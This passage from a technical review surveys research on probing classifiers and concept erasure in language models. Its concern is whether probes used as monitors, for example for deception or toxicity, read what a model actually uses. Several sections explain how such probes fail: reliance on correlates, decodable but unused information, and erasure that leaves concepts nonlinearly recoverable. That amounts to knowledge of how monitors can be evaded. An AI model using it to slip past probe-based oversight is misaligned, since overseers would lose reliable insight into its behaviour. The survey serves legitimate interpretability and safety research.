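This protection disappears when a linear classifier has more than two classes. Such a classifier computes one linear score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. We can subtract 0.5 from h₁ and h₂, so that each of the four activations lies in its own quadrant, and give the four classes the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The activation (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and its scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the classifier outputs the first class. Each of the other activations also gets its own class. The predicted class therefore identifies the row of the table, which reveals the concept completely.

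Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. If flat boundaries divide the activations into regions where the concept is either always present or always absent, a linear classifier with enough classes can leak essentially everything about the concept. After erasing gender from BERT activations of short biographies, they found that classifiers trained to leak gender revealed it almost completely with four to eight classes, though an ordinary profession classifier needn't leak this much.

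The result also undermines earlier researchers' argument that, because a language model's final layer is linear, its output can't depend on a concept that has been linearly erased from the last activation. Only the scores for the next token are linear. Turning them into probabilities, or choosing the highest, is a nonlinear step, and GPT-2 chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

### A failed probe gives only a lower bound on information

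If an activation really contained no information about a concept, no later computation could recover it from that activation. Showing this is much harder than showing linear guardedness. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, explain what a probe can contribute. Let T be the property of interest and R the activation. The mutual information between them satisfies

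I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the entropy of the property, meaning how uncertain it is before anyone sees the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy loss. The two sides are equal only if the probe assigns exactly the right probabilities.

In the exactly-one example, the concept has an entropy of 1 bit and the best linear probe has a loss of 1 bit. Subtracting the loss from the entropy gives a lower bound of 0 on the mutual information, which is actually 1 bit. A poor probe gives a low lower bound but never an upper bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

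Even a complex probe can underestimate how much information activations contain about a concept. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep networks to predict parts of speech from BERT activations in eleven languages. In six of the languages, they extracted no more information from BERT than from fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every context. In Turkish, for example, they extracted 2.67 bits from BERT and 2.80 from fastText. If each BERT activation identifies its word, as they assume, it must contain at least as much information about part of speech as the word's fastText embedding. The shortfall must then come from the probes and the limited training data.

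They also prove that, if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, because one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. They consider the assumption mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, but they do not prove that a trained model satisfies it.

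### Language models that keep their whole prompt

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers, language models that predict text one token at a time, are almost surely injective. This means that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different final-layer activations at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random initialization lands in with probability zero. So the proof only needs one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in the last token, the model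 can pass on that token's embedding. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, a randomly initialized model gives all of them different activations with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of the parameters landing in the exceptional set remains zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step can stretch or bend the parameter space but almost nowhere flattens it, so the parameters still have a continuous distribution after training.

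The theorem has several assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic. This excludes ReLU but includes GELU and SiLU, and all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions of this kind.
- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

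The proof also treats parameters and activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with finite precision. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions, pairs of prompts with the same activation, in six language models. They made about 5 billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts and found none. They also developed an algorithm that recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error, using the activations at every token position of one layer. Recovering a long prompt efficiently from the last activation alone remains unsolved.

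von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the analysis to individual layers and to smooth optimizers such as Adam. His proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to models trained in these ways. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Since 4-bit rounding is much coarser than most models use, collisions are probably rare in practice, although no test can cover all prompts.

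Injectivity makes the third claim false for any concept that the prompt determines, if the concept is present in some prompts and absent in others. For example, if the text alone determines whether it is toxic, so does the last activation. For properties that the text doesn't determine, such as whether its author is sincere, the activation contains as much information as the text, which may be very little.

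The theorem doesn't cover image networks with ReLUs, such as Audi's steering network. ReLUs can give different images the same activation, so Cheng and colleagues may still be right that their network discarded information about traffic in the next lane.

### Hard to decode, or unused

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure on a language model is not due to missing information. This seems right if their assumptions hold, but it also makes the presence of information much less interesting. Their theorem applies at initialization, so a model with random weights already contains all the information about whether its prompt is toxic, even though it has not learned to recognize toxicity.

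"Absent" can still usefully mean "hard to decode". Pimentel and colleagues suggest that research on probes should focus on how easily a readout can extract a property, but they don't define ease of extraction. V-information provides a definition once we choose a family of readouts V. A concept can then be absent for one family and present for another. In the exactly-one example, the concept is absent for linear predictors in the sense of linear guardedness, but two ReLUs are enough to recover it. *LEACE* points out that an activation could also contain a concept in encrypted form, which no practical readout could decode. A claim that a concept is hard to decode therefore has to specify the readouts, and a bound on one linear probe doesn't cover even other linear probes.

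The other meaning of "absent" is "unused". Belrose and colleagues argue that if no readout in V can predict a concept, the model can't use it either, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear readouts of a middle layer aren't expressive enough, because the later layers are nonlinear and could compute something like the ReLU formula above.

But "unused" can't mean that the concept has no effect at all. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof to a model's next-token probabilities. Under the same assumptions, any two different prompts lead to different probabilities, so every detail of the prompt affects the output at least slightly. Whether a particular concept's effect is large enough to matter is an empirical question.

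## Experiments on whether probes read what the model uses

Experiments on trained networks point to two separate reasons why a probe can mislead even when it does well on its test set. First, the probe may respond to a correlate, a feature that tends to occur with the concept in the training data. It may then miss inputs that have the concept without the correlate, and the linking premise can be false wherever one occurs without the other. Second, the probe may respond to information about the concept that the activation carries but the rest of the network ignores. Such a probe can still detect the concept reliably, but we can't tell from its score what the model will do.

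### Why a probe puts weight on a correlate

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a max-margin probe often uses features that are merely correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly. A max-margin probe is the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Logistic regression, a common way to fit linear probes, approaches the same boundary if the classes are linearly separable and training runs long enough.

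Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, c and m. The first, c, is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second, m, encodes a correlated feature in the same way. In the training data, c and m are always equal, so every example is either (1, 1), labelled "present", or (−1, −1), labelled "absent".

The max-margin probe has the shortest weight vector (w₁, w₂) that gives (1, 1) a score of at least 1 and (−1, −1) a score of at most −1. By symmetry the constant is 0, so both conditions reduce to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the concept, satisfy this and have length 1, but the shortest vector that does is (½, ½), with length 0.71. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is 1 divided by the length, so splitting the weight between concept and correlate increases this distance from 1 to 1.41.

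| c (concept) | m (correlate) | In the training data | Score (c + m)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | no | 0 |

If every input in a region has both the concept and the reversed correlate, every score is 0, and a verifier can prove that the score stays below 0.5. This bound is true even though the concept is present throughout. It would also hold over a region where the concept is always absent, so the bound can't be used to tell whether the concept is present. Lowering the threshold to 0 would flag these inputs, but it would also flag inputs with the correlate alone, which have the same score.

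Adding one training input here, (1, −1) labelled "present", would correct the probe, because the shortest solution would then be (1, 0). But counterexamples don't always help. Suppose the concept's feature can also take the values 3 and −3, and the correlate is reversed only in these strong cases. The training data then includes (3, −1), labelled "present", and (−3, 1), labelled "absent". The probe (½, ½) gives them scores of 1 and −1, so it still satisfies every condition and is still the shortest solution. An input with the concept at ordinary strength and the correlate reversed still scores 0.

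Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. The best probe that reads only the concept's features has some training examples nearest to its boundary. If the correlate's features separate the labels on those examples, the max-margin probe gives the correlate some weight. The proof tilts the concept-only probe slightly towards the correlate while keeping the length of its weights fixed. In the example, tilting by an angle θ gives the weights (cos θ, sin θ). The score at (1, 1) rises from 1 to cos θ + sin θ, which is greater than 1 for any small positive θ. Examples such as (3, −1) move slightly closer to the boundary but stay farther from it than (1, 1).

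The theorem assumes that the concept and the correlate occupy separate coordinates and that the activations are centred on zero. Separate coordinates make probing easier, so badly organized activations do not explain the result.

### Correlates in trained text classifiers

Real probes don't meet these assumptions exactly, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on one synthetic and three real datasets. Each dataset has a main task, for which they trained a classifier, and a separate concept for the probe to detect.

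| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender of the author |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Race of the author, inferred from wording and location |

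For the real datasets, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on main-task examples with only one value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words. Since the concept never varied, it could not help the classifier predict the main-task label. They then fitted linear probes for the concept on data in which it did vary. They varied how often the concept label agreed with the main-task label, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards.

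With no correlation, the probe was right about half the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the correlation increased, even though the classifier and its activations stayed the same. The probe was evidently predicting the concept from features of the main task. To confirm this, Kumar and colleagues looked at examples where the two labels disagree. On these examples, the stronger the correlation in the training data, the further the probe fell behind one trained without the correlation.

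In another test the activations did contain the concept, and a probe trained without correlation reached about 94.5% accuracy. Adding correlation raised the accuracy further, but the probe also relied more on the main task's features. A worse probe can therefore score higher if the test data has the same correlation as the training data.

A probe that relies on a correlate makes systematic mistakes. Suppose it detects the concept whenever the correlate is also present, and 1% of inputs with the concept lack the correlate. The probe can then catch 99% of cases overall and still miss every case in a region made up of that 1%. Tests meant to support the linking premise should therefore focus on inputs that have the concept without the correlate. The figures above don't quite do this, because they pool those inputs with ones that have the correlate without the concept, where a mistake is only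 a false alarm.

Kumar and colleagues suggest breaking the correlation with copies of training texts, edited to change the concept and little else. This helps only with correlates that somebody has thought of, a serious limitation for a concept as broad as deception.

They also conclude that the concept's features were absent from the classifiers' activations, but their evidence is a linear probe that performed at chance. Pimentel and colleagues showed that a failed probe gives only a lower bound on the information present. The relevant finding, that the probe read something other than the concept, doesn't depend on that conclusion.

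### Random labels that a probe can learn

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from how the model represents the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from a list of 45, the same as the number of part-of-speech tags in the data. Each word keeps its label wherever it appears. The labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

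A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

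Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

These experiments test what the probe has memorized, not what the model uses. They do show that a property can be decodable even when the model could have no use for it, since Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels after ELMo was trained. But ELMo surely uses word identity, which makes the labels decodable. The main risk for a probe bound is memorization. A toxicity probe that has in effect memorized a list of offensive words would do well on texts that contain them but miss a threat made up of ordinary words.

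Researchers dispute whether selectivity is the right measure. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, so the task doesn't resemble language. A control task always gives "love" the same label, for example, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model predicts random labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it would be the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggest the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe, not the representation, can account for success on random labels.

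A modified control task can test whether a suspected correlate explains a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. To test this, the study shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain their success, though another correlate still might.

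### Properties that the training task made useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that doesn't help with its training task. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training pairs. They made similar sets in which both sentences had singular subjects, or both had singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples in which these properties varied.

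They then tried to decode each property from both kinds of network. For one of the recurrent networks, probes identified tense with 82.79% accuracy when the network's training had kept tense constant and 82.93% when it had not, with chance at 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties, the two figures never differed by more than 2.7 points. The words that determine the labels didn't overlap between the probe's training and test data, so the probe couldn't have relied on memorizing them.

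Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probing accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%. This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not the property had varied in the training data.

A final experiment used strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to say whether two strings begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Its presence was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller activations encoded less of this noise, while the size of the probe made little difference.

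All these probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, so the results don't show that the properties were linearly readable. Ravichander and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the activations changed the output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences was never rewarded for using tense, but its answers might still change if it were given a present-tense sentence. The experiments show that a network can encode a property it didn't need in training.

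Kumar and colleagues used the same method to produce classifiers that don't use a concept. After they removed the correlation, their probes no longer detected the concept, whereas Ravichander and colleagues' probes reached about 80%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different networks and properties, and only Ravichander and colleagues used nonlinear probes. But keeping a concept constant in training doesn't guarantee that it is missing from the activations.

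### Removing a property and measuring the damage

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of the same name for testing whether a model uses a property. The experimenter removes everything that linear probes can find about the property, then measures how much worse the model does at its own task.

Elazar and colleagues used linear probes to remove a property from BERT's final activations, from which BERT predicts the word at each position. They trained a probe for the property, deleted the probe's directions from every activation, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the newest probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

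The table shows results for positions where BERT can see the word, at which it originally predicts about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
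| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting part-of-speech information damaged word prediction far more than deleting random directions did. The comparison is less informative for grammatical dependency, because deleting 738 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions at random already ruins most predictions. Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that is decodable but apparently unused. A probe can identify them about 25 points more accurately than a constant guess, yet deleting them slightly improved word prediction.

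Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how much the property matters to the model. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, presumably a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. This is weak evidence, because with six properties a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also hard to compare across properties, since always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% for dependencies. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. This isn't significant either, and it may partly reflect that more directions are removed for properties with more labels. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that accurate probes can read unused information.

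Even that result depends on the input. When Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict a hidden word from context, removing phrase-end information from its representations lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This small effect suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden. A finding that a model ignores a property therefore applies only to inputs like those in the experiment.

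### Damage to a model that never used the concept

Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing relies on the same kind of probe that puts weight on correlates. The example with c and m shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model's output depends only on m, the correlate. The probe for the concept is (½, ½), and deleting its direction turns the activation (c, m) into

((c − m)/2, (m − c)/2).

Both kinds of training example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), become (0, 0), so the model can no longer read m and has to guess. Under amnesic probing, this would count as evidence that the model had been using the concept, which it never did. Any other linear edit that makes the two class means equal would also make the two kinds of example identical, because each class consists of a single point. The edit also makes the model depend on the concept, because the second number, which the model reads, changes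 from m to (m − c)/2.

Both effects appeared in the experiments. Kumar and colleagues took classifiers trained without variation in the concept, then removed the concept from their activations step by step. If the classifiers didn't use the concept, their accuracy on the main task should have stayed the same, but it eventually fell to chance on the synthetic text at every level of correlation. On MultiNLI it fell to chance at every level except zero, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

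Stopping the removal early didn't avoid the problem. In the synthetic text, one can change the length without changing the number words and see how the classifier responds. With 80% agreement between the labels, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop, which was more than before the removal started.

Removing a property might also remove its correlates, so Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true value of the property back to the model and retraining its last layer. This restored word accuracy to over 92% for every property except grammatical dependency, for which it reached only 73.8%. But the check can't distinguish between a concept and a correlate that always agree. In the example, c equals m on every training input, so giving back c would completely restore the model's performance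 even though the model had been using m.

A drop in performance is therefore evidence that the model uses the property or something correlated with it. This objection doesn't apply to phrase boundaries, since removing them did no damage. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that unchanged performance doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property either, because the model may hold the same information in several places or have another route to the same answer. Ravichander and colleagues conclude only that a model that keeps its accuracy after a property is suppressed doesn't need that property.

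### High scores without use

Instead of deleting information, one can transplant it. Barez and colleagues describe how to do this with a probe. Take an input x₁ that has the property and an input x₂ that doesn't, and replace the part of x₂'s activation that the probe reads with the corresponding part from x₁. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new activation is

h(x₂) + [(w·h(x₁) − w·h(x₂)) / ‖w‖²] w.

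This gives x₂ the same score as x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged in every direction that the probe ignores. If the model's output for x₂ then shifts towards the property, the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

But the direction may not correspond to the concept alone. With the probe (½, ½), the formula turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which reverses both the concept c and its correlate m. A model that uses only m would change its output, and the experimenter might wrongly infer that it uses c. To tell which one the model uses, the experimenter has to change the concept by itself, as Kumar and colleagues did with the length of a text.

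When the output doesn't change, the probe may be reading information that the model ignores. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found this even where the probe was accurate:

- *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the most recent bracket still open, which determines what kind of bracket may close next. Removing the directions that the probes read for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket made it collapse.
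- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. These models collect information for the final answer at a special position called the CLS token. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from this position with about 90% accuracy, but replacing the activation there didn't change the model's answer.
- *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked at two models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe with access to the full activation was near its ceiling at every layer, and a probe limited to one direction did well across the first sixteen. Yet intervening along that direction had by far the most localized effect, peaking at a single layer. In BAGEL, a one-directional probe worked in some layers, but intervening along its direction had no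 effect.

An advantage of the bracket study is that the correct mechanism can be computed explicitly. However, it uses different interventions for the variables it compares, removing directions for two of them and blocking attention for the third. BAGEL's result covers only one direction, so the model could still be using the same information spread over several directions.

These models are small or specialized compared with those that safety researchers want to monitor. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe for whether a language model's input is true or false. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Disabling features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as disabling the features whose directions align most closely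 with the probe's weights. Some of the probe's information was therefore relevant to the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights alone didn't identify which part.

An accurate probe for deception could likewise give an input a high score even if the model's answer doesn't depend on what the probe reads. The probe can still be a good detector, and Barez and colleagues accept probing as a way to find information that is present. But there is reason for caution on unfamiliar inputs, because information the model doesn't rely on could disappear there while the behaviour of interest stays the same.

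### Low scores with use

Some researchers treat decodability as a minimum requirement for use. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which fits linear probes, also describes decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role.

This is right if "decodable" means readable by any possible method, but wrong if it means readable by a linear probe. In the exactly-one example, the next layer can use a concept even though the best linear probe learns nothing about it. Barez and colleagues list it as a misuse of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property isn't encoded.

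A low probe score on one input is even weaker evidence than low probe accuracy that the model does not use the concept. The score changes only when the activation moves along the probe's weight vector w. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so they can move in 767 independent directions without changing the score, and later layers may respond to any of them.

In the example with two types of input, the probe fitted to type A always scores 0 on type B, where h₂ encodes the concept instead of h₁. Suppose the model's output is h₁ + h₂. On type B, the output is then 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so the model uses the concept even though the probe's score never changes. A proof that bounds the probe's score on type B therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent.

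In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, linear probes on the middle layers of counting transformers could only weakly decode the count from positions that show an object, yet changing the activations at those positions changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes at the same positions decoded the count accurately, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer.

The study suggests that each object's position initially holds only local information, which attention later combines into a count. If so, the probes at single positions did badly because those positions didn't yet hold the total. The model was already using the information from which it would compute the total. A bound on a count probe's score could therefore be true at each of these positions even though their activations together determine the answer.

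## Experiments that erase a concept linearly

When one linear probe gives low scores, another that uses a different direction might still detect the concept. Linear concept erasure rules this out for a given dataset by editing the activations until no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Researchers can then train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations. If it succeeds, the activations still contain information about the concept.

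Erasure also makes a probe bound trivially true. Suppose an experimenter deletes a probe's weight vector w from every activation, replacing h with

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

The edited activation has no component along w, so the probe's score equals its constant b on every input. A verifier can immediately prove that the score stays below any threshold above b, over any region. But the edit doesn't change whether a text is toxic or who wrote it. Because the edited activation depends only on the original one, any information that a nonlinear probe recovers from the edited activation was also in the original. Erasure experiments therefore measure how much information about a concept can remain in the activations while a probe bound holds.

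### Testing erasure with a fresh classifier

Early attempts to remove a concept used adversarial training. A network learns its main task while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict an attribute such as a writer's race from the network's activations. Training also adjusts the network to increase the adversary's errors. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that a new classifier trained afterward could still recover the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) cites this as evidence that adversarial training doesn't guarantee removal. The adversary may fail only because the network has adapted to it.

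"Debiasing" methods removed a gender direction from word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that gender information remained. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues cite that work as evidence that embeddings encode gender nonlinearly. Later studies of erasure usually train a new probe on the edited activations.

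### Two ways to erase a concept linearly

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for amnesic probing. INLP fits a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction from every activation with the formula above, and repeats until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label.

One round often isn't enough, because the probe's weight vector may not point along the difference between the class means. For example, let c be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let n be an unrelated feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation is (c + n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which gives c exactly. Deleting the probe's direction leaves both numbers equal to n + c/2. This value is still higher on average when the concept is present, so a new linear probe beats a constant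 guess. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes both the concept and n.

LEACE instead makes the class means equal in a single edit. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then deletes the directions that correlate with the concept, and finally reverses the rescaling. For a binary concept, these steps reduce to

r(x) = x − [a·(x − μ) / (a·s)] s,

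where μ is the mean activation, s is the covariance between the activation and the label, and a = Σ⁻¹s, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector a contains the weights of the least-squares probe, while s points along the line between the class means. LEACE thus measures the concept with the probe's weights but subtracts it along that line. In the example, a is (1, −1) and s is (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts c from the first number and leaves (n, n). One step removes the concept and keeps n. The least-squares probe now gives every vector the same score, so a bound on it is again trivial.

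*LEACE* compares the two methods on BERT activations of short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, which labels each biography with a gender and a profession. After LEACE, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while a linear classifier's accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. INLP did not reduce accuracy to chance with a comparably small edit. When the concept was part of speech, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a linear classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label after INLP.

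### What nonlinear probes recover

Even perfect linear erasure can leave a concept fully recoverable. In the exactly-one example, where the concept is present when exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is 1, the class means are already equal. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and two ReLUs still recover the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe word embeddings, labeled by whether each word has a male or a female bias. Before any edit, every classifier they tried predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label, alternating with an eraser that deleted one direction from the embeddings and updated that direction to increase the classifier's error. Afterwards, a linear classifier was right 54% of the time, but a neural network with one hidden layer was right 97% of the time.

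They also used kernels to train erasers against nonlinear classifiers. A kernel classifier is linear in an expanded list of features, such as products of pairs of activations. In the exactly-one example, adding the product h₁h₂ makes the concept a linear function of the features, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂. The eraser can then delete a direction from the expanded list, and a neural network converts the result back into an ordinary embedding.

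The table shows how accurately various classifiers predicted gender after each kind of erasure. The classifier in the second column uses the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The nonlinear kernels in the columns to its right each have their own settings.

| Kernel used by the eraser | Same kernel and settings | Linear | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
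| Linear | 54% | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Each eraser reduced the accuracy of the classifier it had trained against. But none protected against the neural network, or even against classifiers that used the same type of nonlinear kernel with different settings. With the polynomial eraser, one polynomial classifier's accuracy fell to 59% while another's stayed at 98%. Erasers that combined all the kernels did no better against the neural network.

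The method may be partly responsible, since it deletes only one direction from the expanded list and converts the result back only approximately. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that no edit could defeat every classifier, but it does show that one nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence that another will fail. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers in general, without damaging the rest of the activation, is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

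Nonlinear probes can also recover erased concepts from larger language models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, took activations from the middle layer of each of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts: gender in biographies, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trained a small neural network on the edited activations and tested it on new examples. After erasure with LEACE, the network's accuracy was on average 18.6 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common label. Because they fitted LEACE to the network's training examples, those examples contained no linear signal, so the network must have learned something nonlinear.

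The average hides large differences between concepts. Avitan and colleagues say linear erasure already solves sycophancy. If sycophancy contributed nothing to the average, gender and safety would average about 28 points.

Much of the information LEACE leaves behind is in how activations vary around their mean. LEACE equalizes the mean activation with and without the concept, but the covariance can still differ. In the exactly-one example, h₁ and h₂ always differ when the concept is present and always agree when it is absent, so their covariance depends on whether the concept is present. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the covariances differed most, the average recovery fell from 18.6 to 8.9 points.

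### Edits designed to defeat nonlinear probes

If activations had exactly the same distribution with and without the concept, no probe of any kind could recover it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) aims for this with a method called LEOPARD, which learns which directions to delete by minimizing a measure of the difference between the two distributions. The measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The table shows the accuracy of neural network probes before and after erasure. In the two gender cases, the method applies LEACE first.

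| Data and concept | Before | After | Random guess | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 100.0% | 51.8% | 50.0% | not applicable |
| Biographies, gender | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% | profession, from 80.0% to 54.1% |
| Tweets, race inferred from dialect | 88.0% | 56.8% | 50.0% | sentiment, from 75.8% to 67.4% |

To get the biographies result, LEOPARD kept only 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions, whereas LEACE needs to delete only one to stop linear probes from detecting gender. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%. A nonlinear probe can evidently detect gender in far more of the activation than the one direction LEACE deletes. Some of the loss in profession accuracy was probably unavoidable, because professions correlate with gender.

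Two other methods are designed to preserve more of the other information in the activations. Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues introduced in 2025, repeatedly deletes predictive directions from an expanded feature list, much like the kernel eraser. MANCE trains a neural network to predict the concept, changes each activation to weaken that prediction, and periodically retrains the network on the changed activations. To limit the damage to other information, it changes activations only in directions in which similar, unedited activations vary.

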